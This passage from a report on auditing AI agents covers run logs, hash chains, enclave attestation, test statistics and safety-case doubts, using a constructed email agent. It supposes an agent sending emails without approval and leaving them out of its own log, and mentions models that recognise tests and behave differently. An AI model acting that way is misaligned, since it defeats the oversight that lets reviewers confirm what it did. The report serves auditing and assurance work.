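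Some material will stay secret for commercial reasons, which may be legitimate. The reviewer still has to consider how the restriction affects the evidence, as auditors do when a third party supplies information with conditions attached. If the firm refuses to show anyone outside the company which recipients were entitled to which files, an outsider cannot check claim C, even if the rest of the pack is complete.

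## Run records: who writes them and whether they are complete

Even when a firm hides nothing, its reviewer has to rely on run records that the firm's own software usually wrote. The reviewer has to find out whether the records are detailed enough to settle a claim, whether anyone has changed them, and whether they cover everything the system did.

### What a run record has to hold

The table shows a usable record of one email from the constructed document agent. It adapts a sample from Zhao and adds the versions, settings and inputs a reviewer would need to reconstruct the run.

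| Field | Entry | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Agent, model, prompt template and tool definitions | Tell which system did this |
| Settings | Permissions, approval step on, the model's sampling settings | See what the system could have done |
| Input | The user's request and the files the agent read | Judge whether the action fitted the request |
| Action and its arguments | Send an email to one named address, with an attachment whose hash starts 9f2c | Check the action against the policy |
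| Approval | Grant g-5531, from the authorization server | Look the grant up in the server's own log |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 | Check that the approval came first |
| Output and result | The text of the email, and whether the gateway accepted it | Separate attempts from deliveries |
| Shared identifier | tx-19 | Find the same event in other systems' logs |

Run records can easily omit the arguments of an action. Zhao points to AIMS, a draft internet standard on agents' identities, whose minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the agent sent 400 emails but not who received them.

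Firms also tend to keep settings and approvals in different places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to search experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads to learn which model and prompts were in use and who approved them. The paper proposes putting all of this in one chronological log, where each approval has its own entry with the approver's name, the reason, the scope and any conditions. The bank would then not have to rely on people's memories, although the log would not show why the chatbot gave that advice.

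A shared identifier helps a reviewer match entries, but it is weak evidence that they belong together. Hu and colleagues attached agents' statements to the wrong records to test which checks would detect the swaps. A citation plus a separate log of the run detected 18% of them, and adding a shared run identifier raised the figure only to 23%. Their full receipt detected 99%, because it also fixes the statement's position in the run's output and combines everything in one hash.

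### Hashes, chains, signatures and checkpoints

If a reviewer recomputes a file's hash and it matches the value recorded earlier, the file has not changed since that value was recorded. This check works only if anyone who might edit the file cannot also change the recorded value to match.

A hash chain extends this to a whole log. In the free software library that Ojewale and colleagues wrote, each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous entry's hash, or the fixed word "GENESIS" for the first entry. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash in order and reports the first mismatch. If somebody changes only entry 40 of 400, the check fails at entry 40. But a person who controls the log can also recompute the hashes from 40 to 400, and the new chain will pass.

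A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed an entry. It prevents outsiders from forging entries, but a firm that holds its agent's key can rewrite the log and sign it again.

An outside checkpoint deals with most of this problem. Suppose the firm sends the latest hash in the chain to another party, such as a public timestamping service, every evening. If anybody later changes an earlier entry, recomputing the chain no longer produces the hash that the other party holds. The firm could still rewrite whatever it has logged since the last checkpoint.

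Replaying the chain cannot by itself show that the log is untruncated, because deleting the last fifty entries leaves a shorter chain that still passes. Ojewale and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that replay can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, though they recommend signatures and outside timestamps for stronger protection. They more carefully call the timeline "complete relative to the stored log", which doesn't cover events that never entered the log.

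### Integrity, occurrence and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the system wrote them. Occurrence means the events in the log happened, and completeness means the log includes every event it should. The international auditing standard ISA 315 separates occurrence from completeness, and Zhao applies the distinction to agents.

Hashes and signatures are evidence of integrity only. To test occurrence and completeness, the reviewer needs an independent record, one whose writer the audited party does not control. For the document agent, this can be the mail gateway's log. The reviewer tests occurrence by looking for each email from the agent's log in the gateway's log, and completeness by looking for each email from the gateway's log in the agent's log.

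*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a log kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted errors, while an outside log flagged all 28.

Records can also be incomplete even if nobody has planted anything in them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one batch of 28 runs, Dai and colleagues found gaps from rejected replies in the records of 19. The records looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second log.

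Reading records carefully is much less reliable than comparing them with that second, outside log. Dai and colleagues had three people read each record in a mix of altered and unaltered ones. The majority flagged 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. One AI model flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the unaltered ones. In a test whose rules the researchers fixed beforehand, comparing each record with the log in both directions found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real gaps in 15 of them. These figures come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so results for longer office work may be less clear.

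Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen frameworks for building or running agents and concluded that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. AI models made this judgement by reading the source code, and the human spot checks did not cover it, so the exact count may be wrong. A buyer should still assume that an agent has no independent record unless the seller can show one.

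### One claim in five states of evidence

The March claim is that all the document agent's external emails with attachments complied with policy P-7. Zhao works out what a reviewer could conclude about this claim from five sets of evidence.

In state A, the reviewer has only the agent's settings. The settings show that an approval step exists and that the agent is allowed to email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. That is worth telling the firm, but settings don't record emails, so the reviewer can't tell whether the March claim is true.

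In state B, three logs have matching records of email tx-19. The authorization server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15, all with the same recipient and attachment hash. This email complied with P-7, but the March claim also covers all the other emails.

State C is the press email of 6 March, which has no grant. It contradicts the March claim if the server's log is complete for the whole period when somebody could have approved the email. If people can approve emails days in advance, even one hour missing from the log earlier in the week might have contained the grant.

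In state D, the firm lost an hour of the server's log when it moved its storage. The agent's entry for email tx-31 names no grant and has no shared identifier, so without that hour's log the verdict on this email is undecidable. The reviewer should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

In state E, the agent's log is signed and chained, and passes every check. But the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, so the email breaks P-7 if the agent sent it, but the policy claim doesn't cover emails that employees send. The verdict is undecidable until another record shows who sent it. A mail account that only the agent could use would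 have shown that the agent sent it.

### Same records, different worlds

Suppose the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants, and logs both. In a second case, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in the two cases, so a reviewer who reads only the log must give the same verdict. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

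Zhao proves this as a general lemma. If the same records fit one possible history in which the claim is true and another in which it is false, any rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable". Zhao then proves three corollaries by describing such a pair of histories for each.

Under the corollary on coverage, nobody can support the claim if the agent could always have committed one more violation without changing any independent record. The proof is that the agent could also leave that violation out of its own log, so the records would be the same with or without it.

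The corollary on authorization applies to policies that require a person to approve each action and its details. If the independent records don't show that approval for an action, nobody can support the claim that it was given, because the records could be the same if the person had never approved the action. An approval logged only by the agent is therefore not enough, and neither is one that names the recipient but not the attachment when the policy requires both.

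Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the agent's own log do not help with the coverage problem, according to the corollary on integrity, because they all remain valid if an email never entered the log. A supplier's "tamper-proof log" can therefore be evidence that nobody altered the recorded entries, but it does not prove that the agent broke no rules.

The proofs depend on a model of who can be trusted, and each of its assumptions could fail at the firm.

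| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent and its team may leave actions out of their log but never record one that did not happen | The agent logs an email as sent although the tool returned an error |
| Independent writers are accurate, and the agent's team cannot alter or forge their records | The IT department gives the agent's developers administrator access to the gateway |
| The holder of an account made every approval under it | An employee leaves a computer unlocked, or the agent can use the employee's browser |
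| A complete record holds every event of its kind for the period | A fault loses some entries and nobody notices |

A false entry in the agent's log could lead a reviewer to report a violation that never happened. The other failures are more worrying for the firm's clients, because they can lead a reviewer to support a false claim.

The corollaries' conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The firm would also have to show, for instance, that email can leave only through the gateway. Zhao's standard is strict because it requires a rule that is never wrong in any history the model allows. Auditors normally accept less than certainty, and might reasonably conclude that an automatic log with a good track record is probably complete. The report should then say "probably" and give the reason, so that a client can see that the conclusion depends on trusting the agent's own log.

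### Test runs: the same system, and all of the runs?

A reviewer who receives 299 run records from a test may ask whether they come from the system the firm now uses and whether there were other runs. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, argues that outsiders currently cannot confirm that the system they are using is the one the developer tested, or that the transcript is complete. A product called "Model 4.5" may be a different model tomorrow. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposes three steps.

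1. The developer publishes an identity hash for each version it deploys, and makes the model's output repeatable so that others can replay a test.
2. The tests behind the system card run in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a computer that even its owner cannot look into. The enclave records complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs, and an attestation, which is a signed statement of what software ran.
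3. The developer puts an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to when it will become public, for instance once public models already dominate on every tracked risk. Anyone can then check the hash and the transcripts.

Before the release, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show, without revealing the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), that the hashed model produced particular outputs. Tang only outlines the scheme and reports no trial of the whole of it. The escrow might deter cheating, but the check could come years after customers had decided to trust the model.

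Customers of a hosted model never see its weights, so they cannot compute the identity hash themselves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that addresses this. The developer and the auditor encrypt the model, test code and test data and send them to an enclave. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result in a public log with hashes of all three. When customers later use the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. It stops if the hashes differ and otherwise attaches an attestation to each answer.

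Running a small Llama model in the prototype's enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Enclave attestation can show that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two behave alike. A developer who audits the compressed copy and deploys the original still has to argue that the audit results apply to the deployed model.

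Newer hardware removes much of the overhead. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 processor and found an overhead of less than 5%. The private test prompts came from MLCommons, an AI benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. According to Google DeepMind's announcement (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026), the main aim was to keep the test questions from the model's developer and the model's weights from the evaluators.

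Trask and colleagues explain how each party can tell what software is running. The enclave hashes every layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the list of hashes. Anyone can rebuild the layers above the chip's own firmware from public source code and should get the same hashes. Without the ability to rebuild them, a hash would show only that some fixed program was running, not which one. Each party compares the hashes before sending any data.

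The evaluators still have to trust the chip manufacturers, whose firmware outsiders cannot rebuild, and assume that the cloud provider does not collude with those manufacturers. In the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so an evaluator who distrusted Google depended mostly on the chip manufacturers and would have been better protected on another company's computers. The software hashes also don't show that the weights in the enclave are the ones the public Gemini service uses. Showing this would take a check like the one in the Schnabl prototype.

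Missing runs are a separate problem, because a developer can keep a perfect transcript of every run and show only the best. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier lab that tested 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard, then published the top scorer. All 27 sets of transcripts could have been genuine. By Zhao's reasoning about coverage, nobody can confirm that a list of runs is complete if the developer could have made another run without changing any independent record.

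Keeping test prompts secret from the developer helps make run records complete, because the developer then cannot run the test without the evaluator, who can count the runs. A public log of results helps less if it contains only finished runs. In the Google pilot's design, whoever launches the enclave can switch it off, and Schnabl and colleagues leave deliberate interruptions out of the attacks they consider. Logging the start of every run, as well as its result, would leave a record of abandoned runs.

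The firm with the document agent has an easier option if it buys its model from a vendor, which may keep its own copies of the calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of all 708 calls from one set of runs and found they matched the outside log exactly. If the vendor's records show 310 test runs and the evidence pack has 299, the reviewer can ask about the other 11. A developer that tests its own model on its own computers has no vendor to ask, so it would need to bring in an outside record-keeper before the first run.

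## From single runs to a score for the whole system

Even with a complete set of 600 run records, an analyst has to make several choices to reach a statement such as "the agent picks the wrong recipient in less than 1% of emails", and any of these choices can change the percentage.

### The steps from a run to a claim

The table shows the choices at each step and what a reviewer needs to repeat that step. A suite is a set of tasks that test the same thing.

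| Step | Choices | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Run to graded result | Who or what grades the run, and by which rule | The grading rule, the grader's version and every grade |
| Graded results to task result | How to combine repeated runs, which to exclude, and how to count unfinished ones | Every run of the task, with a reason for each exclusion |
| Task results to suite score | How much each task counts | The list of tasks, with their origins and weights |
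| Suite scores to system-level score | Whether to average the suites or take the lowest | Each suite's score and the formula |
| System-level score to claim | The threshold, and how much to allow for uncertainty | The dated threshold and the calculation |

Someone has to decide, preferably before the runs begin, whether emailing a summary to a client's old address would count as a wrong recipient for the document agent in our constructed example. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a stricter grading rule can raise the measured rate of harm without any change in the model. Graders are often AI models themselves. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to decide whether agents' answers matched the correct ones. To repeat this kind of grading, a reviewer needs the grader's exact version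 and instructions, and should also grade some of the runs by hand.

When testers run a task several times, they have to combine the results into one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt 20 times on a small Llama model and treated the majority result as correct. A single run agreed with that result 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs agreed 95% of the time. But a majority rule is a poor choice for serious failures, because it would pass a document agent that picks the wrong recipient in 4 runs out of 10, which few clients would accept. A few runs may also miss a fault entirely. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at the least random setting, and concluded that testing each prompt only a few times underestimates the risk in use.

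Analysts can also mix up tasks and runs. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been from 4 to 20 bad responses. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, but nobody can calculate it from the card.

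The way evaluators count unfinished runs can change a score a lot. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested a coding agent on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations, with five runs of each. In 42% of cases, some of the five runs finished and others did not. The researchers leave unfinished runs out of the average score and report the completion rate separately. On a task about how RNA molecules fold, 62% of runs finished, with an average score of 0.63. Counting the unfinished runs as zero would lower the average to 0.39. Mustahsan and colleagues count timeouts as wrong answers, since a real user would have received no answer.

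Neither convention works for leaks, because an agent can crash after it has sent the email. The firm would have to look up each unfinished run in the mail gateway's log.

### What a pooled score hides

CatchBench, the benchmark for spotting permissions an agent does not need, shows how much weighting matters. Zhao reran it with fixed software versions and reproduced the full output exactly.

The benchmark's F1 score combines precision (P), the share of flagged permissions that are excessive, and recall (R), the share of excessive permissions that the method flags. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). About 43% of the permissions in the benchmark are excessive, so a method that flags everything has a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.601. The rules based on security guidance have a precision of 0.511 and a recall of 0.910, for an F1 of 0.654. These figures imply that the rules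 flag about 77% of all permissions.

The next table gives the results for each source. The sources take their names from the tools and datasets involved.

| Source | Security rules | Flag everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.448 | 0.388 | +0.060 |
| n8n | 0.411 | 0.154 | +0.257 |
| mcp | 0.644 | 0.654 | −0.010 |
| injecagent | 0.961 | 0.750 | +0.211 |
| sweagent | 0.570 | 0.574 | −0.004 |
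| synthetic | 0.842 | 0.763 | +0.079 |
| All sources pooled | 0.654 | 0.601 | +0.053 |

The rules score lowest on n8n, but that is also where they most outperform a baseline that flags every permission. Few permissions there are excessive, so any method that flags many of them gets a low F1. A buyer who compared only the scores in the second column would wrongly conclude that the rules help least on n8n.

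The pooled score gives every permission equal weight, so sources with long lists of permissions dominate it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one server in the mcp source has 622 permissions. If each source counted equally, the rules would average 0.646 and flagging everything would average 0.547, a gap of about 0.10, which is almost twice the pooled gap. Neither weighting is correct in general, and a firm whose agents resemble one of the sources would do better to look at that source's row.

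The sources also differ in how the researchers decided which permissions were excessive. For crewai, n8n and mcp, they relied on agreement between two AI models. For sweagent, they counted a permission as excessive if the agent did not use it in one recorded run, even though the agent might need it in another run. In injecagent, the permission that the task needs is always listed first, so a rule that keeps the first permission and flags the rest scores a perfect 1.000, whatever those permissions are. This makes the security rules' score of 0.961 on that source weak evidence that they can identify excessive permissions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that only crewai and n8n provide real evidence about the methods, but the two AI models agreed least on those sources.

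### An average or the weakest part?

A system-level score often combines things that differ much more than six lists of permissions do. In its ARIA pilot, NIST used "measurement trees" to summarise different indicators in a single index. NIST still plans to explore how to weight the indicators and carry their uncertainty through to the index, so relying on such an index to settle a close decision would be unwise.

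In Kim and colleagues' prototype for third-party assurance, the assessor rates five stages of a system's life from 1 to 4, and the lowest rating, rather than the average, becomes the overall rating. If four of the stages get 4, 4, 4 and 1, the overall rating is 1 whatever the fifth stage gets, even though those four ratings average 3.25, which would suggest a good system.

The rule is right in this case because a 1 means that the assessor did not have enough access to evaluate the stage. A stage that was evaluated and fell short of baseline expectations gets a 2. An average of 3.25 would count the lack of access as a small amount of quality. Excellent data collection does not make up for it if nobody outside the firm has seen how the system was tested.

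However, the rule creates a bad incentive. A firm that expects a 2 for one stage can refuse access to another and get an overall 1, which some readers may find less damning than a below-standard rating. Readers should therefore look at the ratings for each stage, which the report template also includes.

The rule also discards a lot of information. If even one of the template's 41 subcategories is "lagging" in both process and outcomes, the system cannot score above 2 overall. Poor documentation of one stage can therefore produce the same overall rating as having no way to switch off a harmful model.

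Averages make sense when good results in one place make up for bad ones elsewhere. If the document agent saves ten minutes on most summaries and wastes five on a few, the firm mainly wants to know the average time saved, with each type of summary weighted by how often staff request it. An insurer pricing a policy also wants to know the average loss. When every part is necessary, the weakest part should determine the overall score. An agent that writes excellent summaries but sends them to the wrong people should score badly. A firm can use both methods, as Hsu and colleagues do when they set pass-or-fail minimums and look at averages only for agents that meet them.

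When the parts' scores are probabilities, the analyst has to work out how the parts combine before choosing a formula for the whole system. Suppose an email goes out correctly only if four separate steps all work, and each works 99% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four work only about 96% of the time, so the whole is less reliable than its weakest part. With backup safeguards, the whole can be more reliable than any single safeguard, because an error has to get past all of them.

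### Checking a score in both directions

A reviewer can check the system's score by recomputing it from the suite scores, recomputing those from the task results, and regrading a sample of runs. This can expose a task that the analyst counted twice, a result with no matching run, or an error as small as a miscounted survey answer.

A reviewer who works down from the score to the runs cannot find runs that were left out of the score. Suppose the firm actually tested its agent on 63 tasks and dropped three as "unrealistic" after the agent picked the wrong recipient in them. The remaining 60 tasks all have real runs and correct grades, so the reviewer will find nothing wrong. To find the missing tasks, the reviewer also has to work up, picking runs at random from the model vendor's record of calls and tracing each one to the score.

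### What 600 runs without a failure can show

Suppose the firm now tests the constructed agent honestly on 60 tasks, runs each one 10 times, and finds no wrong recipient in any of the 600 runs. The true failure rate may still be above zero, so the firm wants to know how high it could be.

If the runs are independent, the calculation is the same as for the 299 clean runs earlier, and it has a shortcut called the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate p is about 3/n, which here is 3/600, or 0.5%. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and the 20 is there because 5% is one in twenty.

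But repeated runs of one task are not independent. If the agent handles a task correctly nine times, it will probably do so the tenth time, so the tenth run adds little evidence. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports results for a small coding agent that attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. The agent failed 83 tasks every time, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on the other 35.

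The usual correction is to divide the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new task, and if ρ is 1, every repeat gives the same result. With 10 runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample for 600 runs is therefore 600/5.5, or about 109 runs, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3/109, or about 2.8%.

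The grader may also miss failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the reported failure rate is 0.8p. The test shows that this reported rate is below about 2.8%, so the true rate p could be as high as about 3.4% (the unrounded limit divided by 0.8).

| Assumptions | Effective runs | Upper bound | Failures not ruled out in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, perfect grader | 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
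| Correlation of 0.5, perfect grader | 109 | 2.8% | 28,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5, grader catches 80% | 109 | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Each task counts only once, perfect grader | 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |

The last column shows how many emails could go to the wrong person and still be compatible with the test result. It is not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. A client who hears "600 tests without a failure" may imagine a number much closer to zero than 34,000.

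The assumed correlation between runs can also change the decision. If the firm requires a failure rate below 1%, the agent passes when the analyst treats the runs as independent but fails when the analyst assumes a correlation of 0.5. The firm should therefore set both the threshold and the assumed correlation before anyone sees the results.

The firm cannot estimate the correlation from these 600 runs, because correlation here describes whether failures cluster in particular tasks, and there were no failures. It has to borrow a figure from other studies. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps or tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from documents. These results make 0.5 a reasonable guess, but they are based on whether answers were correct. A rare failure such as a wrong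 recipient could cluster more strongly, for example if it happens only when two contacts have the same name.

Kaur notes that this use of the design effect is only rough, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows each task its own failure rate. With a correlation of 0.5 and a perfect grader, that model gives a bound of about 1.7%, so the rough method is cautious in this example. A firm that would rather not guess the correlation can count each task once, which gives a bound of 4.9%. This bound holds however strongly the repeats depend on one another, as long as the tasks are independent. It seems the best figure to put first in a report, with the lower ones beside it for readers who accept the extra assumptions.

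The 80% catch rate needs evidence too. The firm could plant wrong recipients in 50 runs and count how many the grader catches. If it catches 40, its true catch rate could still be around 68%, which would raise the 3.4% bound to about 4%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If the grader never detects one kind of failure, such as a wrong person in the blind copy field, clean runs can't show that the failure is rare, however many there are.

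The firm would have learned more from 600 different tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues explain why by splitting the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks) / n + (variance within tasks) / (nT)

n is the number of tasks and T is the number of runs of each. For a fixed total of nT runs, the second part stays the same and the first part shrinks as n grows. With 400 runs and five times as much variance between tasks as within them, 100 tasks with four runs each have a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. The same paper gives a simpler error formula that treats every run as independent. A reviewer should not accept that formula for repeated runs of the same task.

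Repeated runs still help to show how consistent an agent is, and Wiedmann and colleagues needed about five to compare configurations reliably. New tasks may also be less independent than they look, because test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 within each template, the effective sample is about 29% of the nominal one.

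### How rare a harm can tests rule out?

Kaur uses similar mathematics to work out when a clean test should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose the reviewer is choosing between two possibilities: the harm rate is p, which is too high, or it is rp, which is acceptable, where r is a fraction such as one half. The chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − rp)ⁿ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives

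Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

A clean result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by Λ, so a smaller Λ is stronger evidence of safety. For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, and possible rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. A reviewer who initially gave the higher rate a 50% probability would lower it only to about 44%.

Suppose the reviewer wants the clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less, with τ = 0.5 if they want to halve them. For small rates, the natural logarithm of Λ is approximately −np(1 − r). Setting this equal to the logarithm of τ gives the number of trials the tester needs:

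n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

If the tester can afford at most N trials, the same equation gives the lowest rate at which a clean result can do the job:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

With 100,000 trials and r and τ both set to 0.5, the limit is 0.693 / 50,000, or about 1 in 72,000. If the reviewer is worried about a lower rate, even 100,000 clean trials will not halve the odds.

The number of trials needed rises quickly as the harm gets rarer or the reviewer asks for stronger evidence. Kaur gives these figures for r = 0.5.

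| Effect of a clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row to use depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks a wrong release is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay would use the last row.

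The table suggests that testing can provide useful evidence about common failures but much less about rare ones. The document agent's 600 runs could halve the odds on a failure rate above about 0.23% if they were independent, or above roughly 1.3% if they were worth only 109 independent runs. Kaur also notes that when harm is common, a single failure can be evidence for the safer possibility. At a failure rate of 1%, a tester would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one suggests that the true rate is lower.

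The limit assumes that the trials are approximately independent and that the grading rule stays the same. Kaur chose the budget of 100,000 trials, and a developer that can run a million automated trials gets a limit ten times lower. The limit also depends on r. Comparing p with a rate of almost zero, instead of half of p, only halves the limit, but the limit rises steeply if the two rates are close together.

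The formula also assumes that testers gain nothing by adapting to the model's answers, but skilled attackers may do much better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of testers would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as after 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the team would instead succeed 85% of the time against a safe model, its failure cuts the odds by only a third.

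These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate the first, a developer needs testers to try their methods on a model known to be unsafe. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Still, for a rare and severe harm, a developer will probably learn more from good attackers than from another 10,000 standard prompts.

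### From the test to real use

These bounds apply to the agent's real work only if the test resembles that work. Suppose the agent always picks the wrong person when two contacts share a surname, and none of the 60 tasks includes such a pair. It will pass all 600 runs and then fail every time the situation comes up in the office. Kaur points out more generally that a clean test puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use without an assumption that links the test to use.

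That assumption is often doubtful. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. Prompts within a benchmark scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to one another, but only about 0.06 for similarity to the real questions. The comparison covers ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Researchers at Princeton University measured the reliability of 14 leading models in twelve ways, using more than 500 benchmark runs. They call their results preliminary but consistent with reports from the field that agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks.

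Accuracy on new questions, even ones of the same type, has to be estimated separately from the benchmark score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". ExecutiveGov explains that benchmark accuracy covers a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy estimates performance on a broader population of similar ones. A buyer usually wants generalized accuracy, but even that covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

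The firm therefore has to argue separately that its test tasks represent the agent's work. The best support would be that the tasks were drawn at random from real staff requests. If the testers wrote the tasks, they should compare them with real requests on the features most likely to cause errors. Suppose half of the agent's real emails go to several people, but only 10 of the 60 test tasks do. If each task is counted once, 10 tasks without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 26% on those emails. The overall bound of 4.9% would hide this, just as the pooled CatchBench score hides the differences between sources.

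The argument also has to cover the agent's settings. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the information users gave an agent affected its results more than model size did, so a score from carefully written test instructions may not apply to a hurried employee's one-line request. Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Once the agent is in use, the firm can check a random sample of its emails every month to estimate how often the agent fails at the work clients care about.

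## Doubts about the case and confidence in the whole

Even with good test results and a monthly check of real emails, someone has to decide how much to trust the whole case. To do that, they need to know the specific reasons for doubting it and how much doubt remains after the firm has addressed them.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim. Each kind needs a different remedy. For example, better logging can resolve a doubt about whether a log is accurate, but not a doubt about whether the log supports the claim.

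### Recording doubts and dealing with them

The people who write a case usually want it to succeed, which makes it hard for them to find its faults. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the team first imagine the case has failed and ask why, and that co-workers who did not work on the case then look for more faults, followed by outsiders. In one example they cite, an external review of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident.

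For the constructed document agent, part of the firm's list of doubts might look like this.

| Doubt | Kind | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emailed a press address on 6 March without a grant | Against the claim that every email with an attachment complied with policy P-7 | The firm confirmed that the email went out | The firm withdrew the claim |
| Nobody knows how often the legal staff miss a disclosure when they read the emails | Against the evidence | The firm planted 40 disclosures, and the staff caught 38 | The managing partner accepted the remaining risk until 30 June |
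| An outsider on an internal mailing list could receive a summary | Against the step from the smaller claims to the top claim | The IT department checked every list and forwarding rule for March and found no outsiders | Answered |

In Assurance 2.0, the strict method that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed, a claim counts as unsupported while a doubt about it is unresolved, and so does every claim that depends on it. This stops a firm from listing an awkward doubt and carrying on as if it had answered it. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a good answer only restores the confidence people had before or raises it further. That probably depends on the reader: someone who was already worried about the mailing lists should be more confident after the check, but someone who had never thought of them should only regain their earlier confidence.

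Accepting a remaining risk is a decision, so the record should name the person who made it. That person needs the authority to stop the agent and an estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Barrett and colleagues found that such an estimate can be impossible for frontier AI. Their example case relies on the developer detecting any new type of AI-enabled cyberattack within a day and having the model offline within a week. Some attacks go unnoticed for much longer, so a doubt remains, but nobody can estimate the damage from a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand harm that the developer did not foresee.

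Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording each doubt. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and arranged the form around six questions:

- What does the doubt affect, and how did somebody find it?
- Why does it matter, and what does it assume?
- Who raised or reviewed it, and what is their expertise?
- When does the problem arise?
- Where in the system, and in what conditions?
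- How will the team reduce or monitor the problem, how reliable is that remedy, and what risk remains?

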